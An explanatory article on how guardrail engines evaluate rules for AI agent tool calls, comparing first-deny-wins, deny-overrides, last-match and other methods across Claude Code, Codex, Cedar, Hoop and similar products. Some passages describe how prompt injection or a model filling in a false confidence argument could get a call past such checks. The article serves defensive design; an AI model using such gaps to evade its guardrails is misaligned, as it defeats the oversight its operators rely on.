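# First-deny-wins policy evaluation in agent guardrail engines: rule order, early stopping and conflicting rules

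## What a guardrail engine decides

A guardrail engine is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a set of rules and decides whether the action may run. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run shell commands, edit files, fetch web pages or query a database, and it may take many such steps on one task without supervision. As rules accumulate, some will conflict over the same action, but the engine must still give one answer. A first-deny-wins engine checks the rules in a fixed order, blocks the action at the first rule that denies it, and skips the rest. Whether rule order affects the result, and what the engine misses by stopping early, depend on details such as what the engine receives and what it returns.

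### From proposal to execution

A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange for Claude models. The application tells the model which tools exist and what inputs they take. When the model requests a tool, the application runs the operation and sends the output back, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. The guardrail engine sits between the request and its execution, before the operation has had any effect.

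*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives the steps as an algorithm for its runtime, the program that hosts an agent and runs its tools. The model may propose several calls at once. The runtime returns an error message for each malformed call, and computes and logs a verdict for every other one. An allowed call joins a batch for execution. If the verdict is to ask, the host application asks a person to decide. If the person approves, the call joins the batch; if they refuse, the model receives a cancellation notice. A denied call produces a refusal message and does not run. The runtime executes the batch only after sorting all the calls, then cleans up the outputs and passes them to the model.

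Commercial products evaluate a call in more stages. In Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude, a call can pass through six, in this order: scripts the developer has attached, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a function the developer writes to decide any call still unresolved. A call that an attached script approves is still checked against the deny rules.

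The essential feature of all these designs is that they check an action before it happens. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the same principle one level down, to the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system. It follows an older idea from computer security, the reference monitor, which evaluates an operation before it takes effect, whereas a logging system can only react afterwards. An engine can check only the calls that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and these have usually finished by the time the application sees the response, so an engine inside the application cannot check them beforehand.

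The engine also has to report a refusal to the model, which will otherwise wait for a result or try again. Agentao returns a message instructing the model not to attempt the denied action by other means. *Sapien* (2026) presents another engine for agents, whose message identifies the argument that failed, the test it failed and the source code of that test. This detail helps an honest agent plan a call that will pass, but it would presumably also help a manipulated one look for a gap in the rules.

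### Why the engine sits outside the model

A developer can instead write the rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, observes that this leaves compliance to the model's own reasoning. The model reads its instructions, the user's request, the web pages it fetches and the files it opens as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page and hope that the model follows them. This technique is called prompt injection.

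The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model cannot be responsible for enforcing limits on its own plan, because that plan is what cannot be trusted. The model can act on the world only through the program that runs its tool calls, so a check at that point works even if the model has been misled. Anthropic similarly says that prompt instructions shape what the model in its coding agent, Claude Code, tries to do, but don't change what Claude Code allows. A hostile web page may lead the model to propose a dangerous command, but it cannot change the rule used to check that command.

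Even when the check runs outside the model, the model can still affect the decision, because a condition may depend on something the model wrote. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an access token that the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's call, but that seems harmless because the tool will act on the same quantity. The support-desk example in *Agentao* is riskier. Its rule lets the agent send a reply to a customer only if the call's confidence argument is at least 0.9, and the model fills in that argument. A model misled by an attacker can write 0.95, and the engine will then allow the reply. The checks in *NOMOS* avoid this weakness by reading only facts from actual tool results and the user's turns.

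Some engines contain a language model, separate from the one that proposes the call. *AgentBouncer* has a fixed profile for common cases and refers everything else to a model that judges whether the access is necessary and safe. This is more flexible but slower. *NOMOS* rebuilt PolicyGuard, in which a model rereads the whole dialogue at every call that would change something, and found that airline simulations took 74 per cent longer on average, with 347 extra model calls across 250 simulations. A fixed check took microseconds and needed no model. However, a fixed check does not take into account what a rule's author intended, so it applies a badly written rule exactly as written.

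### Rules, matches and verdicts

A rule pairs a condition on tool calls with an effect, such as deny, allow or ask. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, builds each condition from a field, an operator and a value: for example, the tool name equals "execute_code", or the token count exceeds 4096. Its four effects reduce to allow and deny, because "audit" allows the call and logs it, and "block" means the same as deny. Cedar, the policy language in Amazon's product, divides the condition into two parts. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a scope specifies who may do what to which resource, and a further condition can test the tool's arguments. In OpenAI's *Rules*, the manual page for the coding agent Codex, a condition is the opening words of a command. Rule writers can add sample commands that the rule should and should not match, and Codex checks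 these when it loads the file.

A rule matches a tool call when the call meets the rule's condition. The verdict is the engine's final decision to allow the call, deny it or ask a person. A rule's effect is described in the same terms but belongs to that rule alone, so a rule whose effect is allow can match a call that the engine denies because another rule prevailed.

Jin and colleagues write the engine's task as a function with three possible outcomes:

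D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here T is the set of tools, A the set of possible arguments, Σ the current state of the runtime and P the policy in force, and "prompt" means asking a person. A rule has four parts, r = ⟨q_n, q_a, q_s, o⟩: a test on the tool's name, a test on the arguments, a test on the state, and an outcome o. It matches a proposed call p, with name p.n and arguments p.a, when all three tests succeed:

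match(r, p, Σ) = q_n(p.n) ∧ q_a(p.a) ∧ q_s(Σ)

Because the state is among the inputs, the same call can receive different verdicts at different moments. A write to a file may pass in one session and fail in a read-only one, and a rule that caps the number of tool calls will let the fifth through and stop a later one that is identical to it. The function fixes what goes in and which answers can come out. It leaves open how the engine gets from many matching rules to one answer, and the whole subject of rule order lives in that opening. (Jin and colleagues report no measurements of their system, so the formalism is useful as vocabulary and not as evidence that the design works.)

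Engines handle the third outcome, asking a person, less uniformly than the other two. Cedar has no ask effect. Anthropic's kit has a mode for unattended agents that denies every call it would otherwise ask a person about. When a person does answer, the answer may change the rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAGENT, an engine that lets the user allow a call once or always allow the pattern. If the user chooses the second option, the engine writes a new allow rule. Claude Code and Codex save rules from their approval prompts in a similar way. A rule list can therefore grow one approval at a time without anyone reviewing the whole list.

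### When several rules match, and when none does

A guardrail engine needs one way to handle calls that match several rules and another for calls that match none. Its decision when no rule matches is the default verdict. The two methods are independent, and products combine them differently, but they are easy to confuse, perhaps because "deny wins" and "deny by default" sound like the same policy.

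According to AWS, Cedar lets a matching forbid override every matching permit and denies any call that matches no policy. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* also ranks deny above allow, with a request for approval in between, but by default it allows a call that matches no rule. Comparing only how the two products resolve conflicts between allow and deny would miss this difference.

Agentao's default depends on the tool. If no rule has settled the call, the runtime asks a person when the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, which describes its treatment of malformed calls and unknown tools better than it describes this default.

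Microsoft's *Policy Engine*, a tutorial for the company's toolkit, puts the default verdict in a separate field from the rules. When the default decides a call, the engine records no matching rule, so a reader of the log can tell whether the verdict came from a rule or from the default. One of the tutorial's sample policies, meant for production, sets the default to deny. Its last rule matches every call that names a tool and has the effect "audit", which permits the call. Any such call that gets past the five denying rules above it will match this rule, so the default never applies to an ordinary tool call. The policy therefore works as a deny list, permitting whatever its rules don't forbid, although its default suggests an allow list, which would forbid whatever its rules don't permit.

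### Four rules and five calls

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent run shell commands under the following list of rules. The agent uses git, a program that records versions of a project. The command "git push" uploads changes to a shared copy of the project, which has separate lines of work called "main" and "docs".

1. Allow "git *"
2. Deny "git push *"
3. Allow "git push origin docs"
4. Deny "rm *"

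The patterns follow Anthropic's documented conventions for Claude Code. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, and a pattern without one matches a single exact command. The space before a final asterisk is part of the pattern, so rule 4 matches the deletion command "rm" with whatever follows it, but not "rmdir". The developer presumably wants the agent to use git freely but not to upload anything, except to the documentation, or delete files.

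Now let the agent propose five calls.

| Tool call | What it would do | Rules that match |
|---|---|---|
| "git status" | Show which files have changed | 1 |
| "git push origin main" | Upload to the main line of work | 1, 2 |
| "git push origin docs" | Upload to the documentation | 1, 2, 3 |
| "rm -r build" | Delete the folder "build" | 4 |
| "curl" with a web address | Fetch a page from the internet | none |

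Both uploads match rules with opposite effects, so the engine needs a way to resolve conflicts. The "curl" call needs a default verdict. Reordering the four rules would change only the numbering in the last column, because each condition depends on the call, not on the other rules. Order can affect the result only afterwards, when the engine turns matches into a verdict.

The column depends on the pattern language. If the third call ended with the option "--force", rule 3 would not match it, because the rule's pattern matches only the exact command. Under the prefix matching that OpenAI uses for Codex, a rule with the same four words would still match.

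### One behaviour under several names

Products document first-deny-wins, or something close to it, under various names. The agent framework Definable has a mode called "fail_fast", which stops at the first block, and an alternative called "run_all". Microsoft uses "short-circuit deny" for a chain of checks in which every check must allow the call and the first denial ends the chain. The actionguard library uses the term "deny-overrides", and when it runs quick local checks before slower ones, a local denial ends the evaluation before any network request. AI Agent Assembly uses "most-restrictive-wins" for merging the policies of an organisation, its teams and its agents. Claude Code has no label for its method. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match determines the outcome.

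"Fail_fast" means that the engine stops at the first denial, while "deny-overrides" means that a denial takes precedence over every allow. An engine can give denials this precedence without stopping early. Codex, for example, applies the strictest effect among the rules that match, and its test command prints the matching rules alongside the strictest decision.

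## First-deny-wins: the procedure and what it guarantees

In its plainest form, a first-deny-wins engine holds a numbered list of n rules, and each rule can do only two things with a tool call: deny it, or pass it on to the next rule. The procedure takes four lines:

```
for i = 1 to n:
    if rule i denies the call:
        return deny, with rule i's reason
return allow
```

The last line makes "allow" the default verdict. An engine can replace that line, as Claude Code does with its ask and allow rules. This doesn't affect which calls the loop denies.

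The clearest documented case is Hoop, a proxy between a client and a database or web service that reads each request before forwarding it. Hoop's *Guardrails* describes a rule set as an ordered deny list. The first matching rule that denies wins, and a request that matches no rule is forwarded. The sample configuration for a database called "appdb" has one rule that denies any statement that drops, deletes or truncates data, and another that denies any statement containing a Brazilian taxpayer number.

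Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's record and identifies the customer by taxpayer number. Both rules would deny the query, so the record is not deleted, whichever rule comes first. The agent reads "destructive statements are not permitted on appdb" if the rule on destructive statements comes first, and "do not put a taxpayer id in a query" if the other rule does.

### Why order cannot change the verdict

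Let D_i be the set of all calls that rule i denies. The set of calls that the engine denies is then the union of these sets, meaning every call that belongs to at least one of them:

D = D_1 ∪ D_2 ∪ … ∪ D_n

To see this, take any call c. If c belongs to none of the sets, every rule passes it, the loop runs out and the engine allows it. If c belongs to at least one, let k be the lowest number for which D_k contains c. Rules 1 to k − 1 pass the call, so the loop reaches rule k, which denies it. The engine therefore denies c exactly when c is in D, and the reason it reports is

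reason(c) = min { i : c ∈ D_i }

Reordering the rules renumbers the sets but doesn't change their contents. A union doesn't depend on the order of its sets, so D stays the same and every call keeps its verdict. The reported reason can change, because any rule that denies a call can become the reason if someone moves it to the top of the list.

Adding a rule that denies a set of calls E, at any position, changes the denied set from D to D ∪ E. Every earlier denial stands, and only calls in E but outside D change, from allow to deny. Somebody adding a rule therefore doesn't need to read the rest of the list to know that existing denials will be preserved, but they still have to work out what legitimate work the new rule will block.

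The same property prevents a rule from making an exception to another rule's denial. A developer who has denied "git push *" cannot allow pushes to the documentation by adding another rule, and has to narrow the condition of the existing one.

These proofs are short enough to check by hand, but real policy engines are more complicated. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe an engine they built for agents that use a command line. They wrote its policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The results they report proving in Lean include order independence and a monotonicity property for overriding denials.

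The reported reason doesn't affect the verdict, but it matters because the model uses it to plan its next call. An agent told only about the taxpayer number may look up the customer's account number, retry the deletion and be blocked by the other rule. The check in *NOMOS* returns either ALLOW or BLOCK(r), where r names a rule. In a first-deny-wins engine, reordering the rules can change r but not whether the call is allowed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another engine with rules written in Lean, returns the failed rules together with a hint. The set of rules that deny a call is the same in every order, but an engine has to keep checking after the first denial to find them all.

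### Joining rule lists

Hoop relies on these results when it combines an operator's common rules for every connection with further rules for one database. It puts the database's rules first and the common ones after them. Whoever configures the database can therefore add restrictions but cannot loosen the common rules, and a message written for that database takes precedence over a general one.

Hoop says correctly that an added rule can never turn a denial into permission. Its further claim that an added rule can only change which message the user reads is slightly too strong, because the rule can also deny a request that used to go through. Hoop's *Config File Reference* similarly claims that joining the lists cannot change the outcome. Joining them can change it, although the order in which Hoop joins them cannot.

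For masking rules, which hide values in a database's replies, a database's own list replaces the common one instead of being joined to it. If Hoop joined the two lists, one rule might hide a card number completely while another left the last four digits visible, and the engine would have to choose between them. Two denials never conflict in this way, because a call gets the same verdict whether one rule denies it or both do.

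An operator can also express a list of permitted tools as a deny rule. Hoop has a rule type for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent over the Model Context Protocol. The rule takes a list of allowed tool names and denies every tool that matches none of them. It never grants anything, so the union formula still applies. Joining such rules cannot permit a tool by accident, but it can easily leave an agent unable to work. If one rule allows only names beginning with "get_" and another only names beginning with "list_", together they block every tool, because no name begins both ways.

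### Four conditions behind the proof

The proof treats each rule as a fixed set of denied calls. A real rule fits that description only if four conditions hold, and each can fail in simple cases.

1. Each rule only denies or passes. Suppose that an allow rule can also end the search. With Allow "git \*" ahead of Deny "git push \*", the command "git push origin main" runs. With the two rules swapped, the engine blocks it.

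2. All rules see the same unaltered input. Strands Agents' *Interventions* documents a toolkit in which a check can rewrite a call, and later checks see the rewritten version. One sample check removes US social security numbers from outgoing emails. Add a rule that denies emails containing such numbers. If the removal runs first, the email goes out without the number; if the denial runs first, the email does not go out at all.

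3. No rule's answer depends on whether another rule ran. Suppose one rule marks the session as sensitive whenever a call names a secret file, and another denies uploads from sensitive sessions. An agent then tries to upload the secret file. The engine blocks the upload if the marking rule runs first and allows it otherwise. A rule that counts calls can cause similar trouble, because it misses any call that an earlier rule has already blocked.

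4. Every rule returns an answer. Suppose a rule looks up an email's recipient in a staff directory, the directory is offline, and the engine reacts to the failed lookup by abandoning the check and sending the email. A rule further down that would have denied the email never runs. Placed ahead of the lookup, it would have blocked it.

These conditions allow rules that depend on earlier events in a session. In the main example in *Tether*, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and then tries the upload again. The engine allows the first upload and denies the second because the file now carries a "sensitive" label. Sistla and colleagues have the engine update its labels when it approves an action, not when a rule runs, so one rule does not change the labels that the next one reads.

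Language designers can secure some of the conditions in advance. *Cedar* (2024), the paper on the policy language that Amazon uses, explains that evaluation order does not matter because policies have no side effects, so one policy cannot alter what another reads, and no general loops, so evaluation always finishes. A policy can still fail, for instance by reading an attribute that does not exist. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine then ignores that policy. Order remains irrelevant because the failed policy has no effect in any position, but this also means that a policy written to forbid an action does not forbid it when the policy fails.

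Hoop's engine enforces much of this by rejecting certain rules at startup. It refuses to load rules with malformed text patterns and ordinary rules whose action is to warn or to request approval. It never rewrites requests.

The only other effect Hoop permits is "defer", which records a finding and lets evaluation continue. If no rule denies the request, Hoop passes the findings to Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine, for a decision. Deferring preserves the guarantee, although Hoop's documentation doesn't explain why. If any local rule denies a request, the request never reaches Open Policy Agent, whatever the order. Otherwise Hoop evaluates the entire list, so the findings are the same in every order.

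### Joch and lists with mixed effects

Joch, a control layer for agents built on different frameworks, has a similar loop but a wider range of effects. According to Joch's *Policy Engine*, rules run in declared order and a denial ends evaluation. One of the sample policy's four rules requires a person's approval before the agent writes to an outside system, and another redacts personal data. The other two deny calls to model providers not on the approved list and calls in a run that has cost more than five dollars.

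Swapping the two denying rules doesn't change any verdict. Moving the approval rule can, depending on what happens after a person approves the call. If evaluation continues, a later rule can still deny the call, so the order only affects whether someone is asked to approve a call that is then denied. If approval lets the call run immediately, an over-budget call can run when the approval rule comes before the cost rule. Joch's *Policy* specifies that a request for approval can become a denial after 30 minutes, but not what happens after an approval.

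Redaction raises a similar doubt. Joch redacts personal data before the call leaves its gateway, but its documentation does not make clear whether later rules examine the original or the redacted text. If they examine the redacted text, a rule that denies calls containing personal data works only if it comes before the redaction. Joch's guarantee therefore holds for its deny rules considered alone, but it is unproven for a policy like Joch's own sample.

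Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* is more explicit about combining several policy engines, such as one run by a security team and one run by a platform team. If any engine denies a call, the call is denied, and it goes ahead unchanged only if all of them allow it. The union formula therefore applies to engines as it does to rules, provided that each engine receives the same request. When several engines edit a call, Joch merges the edits in declared order, so order can affect the content of a call that goes through. A designated approver can also override a particular denial and release the blocked call.

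A system can offer effects like these without making the result depend on rule order. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that decides whether a call may proceed, narrows the request and filters the response in fixed stages. Within each stage, it applies the most restrictive result. If one rule caps a query at 50 records and another at 100, the cap is 50 in either order. Edits to free text generally can't be ranked by restrictiveness, so the engine needs a separate fixed procedure for overlapping masks. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that the order of matching rules does not affect the resulting plan.

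### Older tests for a reasonable policy language

Questions about how rules combine long predate AI agents. In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) defined several properties related to how easily a person can predict what a policy will do. They divide decisions into those that grant access and those that do not. They present the properties as descriptions, not requirements, and had not yet tested whether people find languages with these properties easier to understand.

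Independent composition holds when a policy's decision depends only on the request and on what each part of the policy separately decides about it. First-deny-wins has this property under the four conditions. Independent composition does not guarantee order independence. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi prove that a simplified version of XACML, a standard access-control language, has independent composition, even though one of its ways of combining rules is to take the first rule that applies, whether it permits or denies. With that method, the outcome can depend on the order of the separate decisions. When every answer is either "deny" or "pass", order doesn't matter, because the verdict is "deny" exactly when at least one answer is "deny".

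Their definition of monotonicity runs in the opposite direction from the guarantee proved above. A way of combining rules is monotonic, in their sense, if adding a rule can never turn a granted request into a refused one. Any deny rule that refuses a request the other rules would grant violates this. Their counterexample is a policy that lets everyone read a log until someone adds a rule that denies doctors access.

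The reasoning behind the definition supports deny lists better than the definition itself does. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi were concerned that someone reading through a policy that mixes permissions and denials may see the apparent answer switch from refusal to permission and back. In a pure deny list, the apparent answer starts at "allow" and can change only once, so the reversed property gives the reader the same benefit.

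Deny lists lack safety, the property that a request with missing information never gets access that the complete request would not. Under the rule against doctors, a doctor's request fails if it states the role but succeeds if it leaves the role out. In a safe language, somebody would have to submit false information to gain undue access, not just omit something. Designers of a guardrail engine therefore need to know who supplies the facts that a deny rule tests, and whether an agent can omit them.

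Tschantz and Krishnamurthi suggest that a designer could make XACML safe by removing the rules that deny access, but that would leave a deny list empty. A less drastic remedy is to write the deny rule so that missing information triggers it. In Hoop, a rule on the headers of a web request (the labelled fields sent with it) can list the unsafe values, but then a request without the header gets past the rule. The rule can instead list the safe values and deny everything else, including a request without the header. Hoop recommends this second form for anything that needs protection, because it also covers requests that the rule's author did not think of.

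## Other ways to settle a conflict between rules

A list of only deny rules has no conflicts. Conflicts can arise when a list also contains rules that allow a call or ask a person about it, because one call can then match rules with different effects. For example, the coding agent's list from the first section has four rules, in this order: allow "git \*", deny "git push \*", allow "git push origin docs" and deny "rm \*". A push to the main branch matches the first two, and a push to the docs branch matches the first three.

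### Eight methods on one list

The table gives the verdict on both uploads under first-deny-wins and seven other methods, with the number of the deciding rule.

| Method | What decides | "git push origin main" | "git push origin docs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-deny-wins | The first matching deny rule; allow rules only pass the call on | Deny (2) | Deny (2) |
| First-match | The first matching rule, whatever its effect | Allow (1) | Allow (1) |
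| Last-match | The last matching rule, whatever its effect | Deny (2) | Allow (3) |
| Highest-priority | The matching rule with the largest priority number | Deny (2) | Allow (3) |
| Most-specific | The matching rule with the narrowest condition | Deny (2) | Allow (3) |
| Deny-overrides | Any matching deny rule, over every matching allow rule | Deny (2) | Deny (2) |
| Allow-overrides | Any matching allow rule, over every matching deny rule | Allow (1) | Allow (1, 3) |
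| Strictest-verdict | The strictest effect among the matching rules: deny, then ask, then allow | Deny (2) | Deny (2) |

Each of the other three calls gets the same result in every row, because the methods can give different results only for a call that matches rules with different effects.

Last-match, highest-priority and most-specific all block the first upload and permit the second, which is presumably what the developer wanted. First-match permits both uploads because the broadest rule comes first. Reversing the order of the first three rules would fix this. Reordering doesn't help under deny-overrides, because rule 2, wherever it is in the list, blocks the upload to the documentation.

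The highest-priority row assumes the developer gave the four rules priorities of 10, 20, 30 and 40. If rule 2 had a priority of 100 instead, the engine would deny both uploads. Priorities can reproduce several of the other methods. The engine behaves as first-match if priorities decrease down the list and as last-match if they increase. If every deny rule has a higher priority than every allow rule, the engine gives the same verdicts as deny-overrides until somebody adds an allow rule with an even higher priority.

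"Most specific" needs a definition. Let M(r) be the set of calls that rule r matches. Rule r is more specific than rule s when M(r) is a proper subset of M(s), so that s matches everything r matches and something else besides. The three git rules nest neatly in this sense:

M(3) ⊂ M(2) ⊂ M(1)

Many pairs of rules overlap without either one containing the other. Suppose a list contains allow `git * docs` and deny `git push *`. Both match `git push origin docs`, but the first also matches `git pull origin docs` and the second also matches `git push origin main`. Neither is more specific than the other, so the engine needs a second method to break the tie.

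Deny-overrides and allow-overrides can be written with two sets. Let A contain every call that at least one allow rule matches, and D every call that at least one deny rule matches. Each method then sorts the calls as follows, with the default verdict for calls in neither set:

deny-overrides: deny D, allow A \ D

allow-overrides: allow A, deny D \ A

A \ D is everything in A that is not in D. A and D are unions, so the order of the rules affects neither method. Under deny-overrides, a new allow rule enlarges A but cannot permit a call that is already in D, and under allow-overrides, a new deny rule cannot block a call that is already in A.

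### Why deny-overrides and first-deny-wins agree

Deny-overrides specifies a result, unlike first-deny-wins, which is a procedure. The two give the same verdict on every call if the default is allow and the four conditions from the previous section hold. Both block every call that a deny rule matches. Any other call passes through the first-deny-wins loop and is allowed. Deny-overrides also allows it, because either an allow rule matches or no rule matches and the default applies.

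Allow rules therefore have no effect in such an engine. A developer could delete rules 1 and 3 from the list above without changing any verdict. Under deny-overrides, allow rules matter only when the default is to deny or to ask.

The same connection appears in the access-control standard XACML. In version 3.0, the standards body OASIS specifies each method of combining rules in binding pseudocode, accompanied by a non-binding English description. That version added a method called "permit-unless-deny". Its pseudocode goes through the rules, returns "Deny" at the first denial and returns "Permit" if it reaches the end, which is exactly the first-deny-wins loop with an allow default. The English description has no loop and simply gives the result as "Deny" if any decision is "Deny" and "Permit" otherwise.

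XACML's deny-overrides also stops at the first denial, but it keeps track of whether any rule has returned "Permit". Leaving aside rules that fail, if it reaches the end without a denial, it returns "Permit" if any rule did and "NotApplicable" if no rule applied. "NotApplicable" leaves the default verdict to another part of the system, so a designer who wants deny-overrides has to choose a default separately, while permit-unless-deny has one built in.

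An XACML engine does not have to run these loops, because OASIS accepts any implementation that produces the specified result. For deny-overrides and permit-unless-deny, OASIS lets the engine process the rules in any order, but warns that the set of obligations it returns can vary, as the reported reason does in Hoop. Obligations are instructions that rules can attach to a decision, such as a requirement to log the access, and an engine that stops at the first denial may never reach the rules that carry them. XACML also has "ordered-deny-overrides", which works like deny-overrides except that the engine must process the rules in the order listed, presumably for policies where this variation matters.

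The standard also defines the reverse of both methods. "Permit-overrides" is the table's allow-overrides. "Deny-unless-permit" returns "Permit" at the first rule that permits the call and "Deny" if none does, so deny rules have no effect. "First-applicable" is first-match.

XACML's remaining method, "only-one-applicable", combines whole policies and returns "Indeterminate" if more than one of them applies to a request, even when they would have agreed. "Indeterminate" is the standard's result for a decision that the engine could not reach. An organisation could use this method to find overlaps between policies that it had meant to keep separate, but in a guardrail engine every exception to a policy would produce an error.

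### Explicit denials in AWS and Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long applied deny-overrides with a deny default in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* defines an explicit denial as one that comes from a matching deny statement, and an implicit denial as one that occurs when no statement either denies or allows the request.

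The page's sample policy produces both implicit and explicit denials. One statement allows every IAM action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and another denies every action whose name ends in "Report". Creating a new policy is implicitly denied because neither statement covers it. The action that reads the organisation's access report is explicitly denied because its name ends in "Report", even though it begins with "Get". Adding a policy that allows the creation of policies would make that action work, but adding one that grants access to IAM reports would leave them blocked, because an allow cannot override an explicit denial.

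According to AWS's draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud (2025), the enforcement code first searches all the policies that apply to a request for an explicit denial, and a single one makes the decision final. If it finds none, it goes through the different types of policy, including limits on a whole organisation, policies on the resource, policies on the user and restrictions on the session. At most of these stages, the request fails unless something allows it. One exception is that a policy on a resource that names a user directly can grant access even if the user's own policies don't, but this overrides only an implicit denial, meaning a lack of permission. AWS's *Evaluation logic*, a page for its notification service, adds that the order in which policies are evaluated doesn't matter.

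Cedar, the policy language that Amazon uses for agents, has the same semantics in a more compact form. Suppose C_S is the set of policies whose conditions a request meets. *Cedar* defines the verdict as follows:

allow if forbids(C_S) = ∅ and permits(C_S) ≠ ∅; otherwise deny

The engine allows the request only if the set contains at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. In the paper's example, a to-do application called TinyTodo has one policy that lets any user create a list and another that forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request to create a list matches both, so the engine refuses it.

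The paper says that decisions do not depend on the order in which the engine considers policies, and that its team used Lean to prove Cedar's main properties. The detailed list of proofs is a little narrower than this suggests. Three of them concern conflicts and defaults: a matching forbid means denial, the absence of a matching permit means denial, and every allowed request has a matching permit. The third restates the second. All three would still hold if an engine sometimes denied a properly permitted request because of policy order. Cedar's definition rules this out because the decision depends only on what the set of policies contains, and a set has no order. *How We Built Cedar* states in words the property missing from the list, that the engine allows a request when at least one permit and no forbid is satisfied.

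Because order is irrelevant, Cedar can also avoid evaluating most policies. It indexes policies by the user and resource they name, and evaluates only those that could apply to the request. One of the Lean proofs shows that the skipped policies could not have matched. In the paper's tests, this made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average when the policies used Cedar's templates. A first-match engine could use a similar index, but it would have to put the selected rules back in their original order before choosing one.

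### What six agent engines do

Claude Code and Codex both use the strictest verdict, although Anthropic describes a procedure (deny, then ask, then allow, with the first match deciding) and OpenAI a result (the strictest matching effect). Going through the effects from strictest to mildest and stopping at the first match always finds the strictest match, so the two descriptions are equivalent. (OpenAI labels Codex's rules experimental and warns that they may change.)

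The phrase "first match" in Anthropic's description can mislead because it refers to the order of the three effects, not the order in which the rules are written. Making a rule more specific doesn't give it priority either. A deny rule on "aws \*", which covers every command to Amazon's cloud, also blocks "aws s3 ls", a command that only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. An ask rule also prompts the user even when a narrower allow rule matches.

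According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker Agent, a program that runs agents from a configuration file, checks deny patterns first, then allow patterns, then ask patterns. Denials still win, so it gives the same verdicts as Claude Code on the example list. But if a developer allows "git \*" and adds an ask rule for "git push \*", Claude Code and Codex would ask before every upload, while Docker Agent would upload without asking because the allow pattern matches first. Docker tells users who want a confirmation to narrow or remove the allow rule. Three of the four safety modes that a user can choose also override ask entries in an agent's configuration. A developer who copied a policy from Claude Code to Docker Agent would keep all the prohibitions but could lose confirmations without any warning.

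The coding agent OpenCode uses last-match. OpenCode's *Permissions* advises users to write the broad rule first and put the exceptions after it. The agent's built-in policy shows why this is useful. Its first rule allows everything. The next two make the agent ask before reading a file whose name ends in ".env" or contains ".env.", since developers often keep passwords in such files. The fourth makes an exception to those two by allowing files ending in ".env.example", which usually show the format without the passwords. Under the strictest-verdict method, the fourth rule would have no effect, and the agent would ask every time before reading one of these templates.

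In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the matching rule with the highest priority determines whether a tool call is allowed, denied or referred to the user for approval. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, each rule has a number from 0 to 999, but its final priority also depends on who issued it, so an administrator's rules outrank a user's. By default, Gemini CLI asks before running a shell command. It also has a mode that approves every tool automatically. In that mode, the built-in rules that require approval remain in place, but a single high-priority rule that allows everything overrides them.

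Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lets the operator choose how to settle conflicts between rules. Its *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* lists four strategies: deny-overrides, allow-overrides, highest priority and most specific. If an organisation-wide rule with priority 100 denies a call and a rule for one agent with priority 50 allows it, deny-overrides and highest priority deny the call, while allow-overrides and most specific allow it.

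By default, the toolkit applies the matching rule with the highest priority, although Microsoft describes deny-overrides as the safest choice for most enterprise deployments. Under this default, a rule's effect can depend on which other rules are loaded. One sample rule, with priority 80, allows any request of up to 256 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and carries the message that small requests are "always allowed". Another, with priority 100, denies any message containing the word "secrets". If an operator loads both, the engine denies a short message containing that word, despite the first rule's message, because the deny rule has higher priority.

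Microsoft's most-specific strategy also differs from the one in the table because it ranks rules by where they apply, without comparing their conditions. A rule for one agent beats a rule for one tenant (a customer or team sharing the system), which beats a global rule. If all four git rules were in one agent's policy, they would be equally specific, so their priorities would decide the result. None of these six engines ranks rules by how narrow their conditions are. This may be partly because overlapping patterns have no natural ranking and partly because few people could predict the result in a long list.

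Several of these engines use a different method for a call that contains more than one action. For example, the shell command "git add . && rm -rf /" stages files in git and then tries to delete the whole disk. Codex splits a simple command of this kind into its parts, gets a verdict on each and applies the strictest. Claude Code blocks the whole command if a deny rule matches any part of it. When an edit touches several files, OpenCode uses the last matching rule to decide about each file, but a single denial blocks the whole edit. If no file is denied, a single "ask" verdict is enough to prompt the user.

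OpenCode has good reason to combine the two approaches. Two rules that match the same action are competing descriptions of it, and the later or narrower one may well be better. But when a call contains two actions, both will happen. Permission for the first is no evidence about the second, so an exception that allows the first shouldn't override a rule that denies the second.

### The argument over exceptions

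The engines return different decisions for "git push origin docs" because their designers made different choices about exceptions. Claude Code, Codex, Docker Agent, IAM and Cedar do not let a narrow permission override a broad prohibition. OpenCode does if the permission comes later, and Gemini CLI does if the permission has a higher priority.

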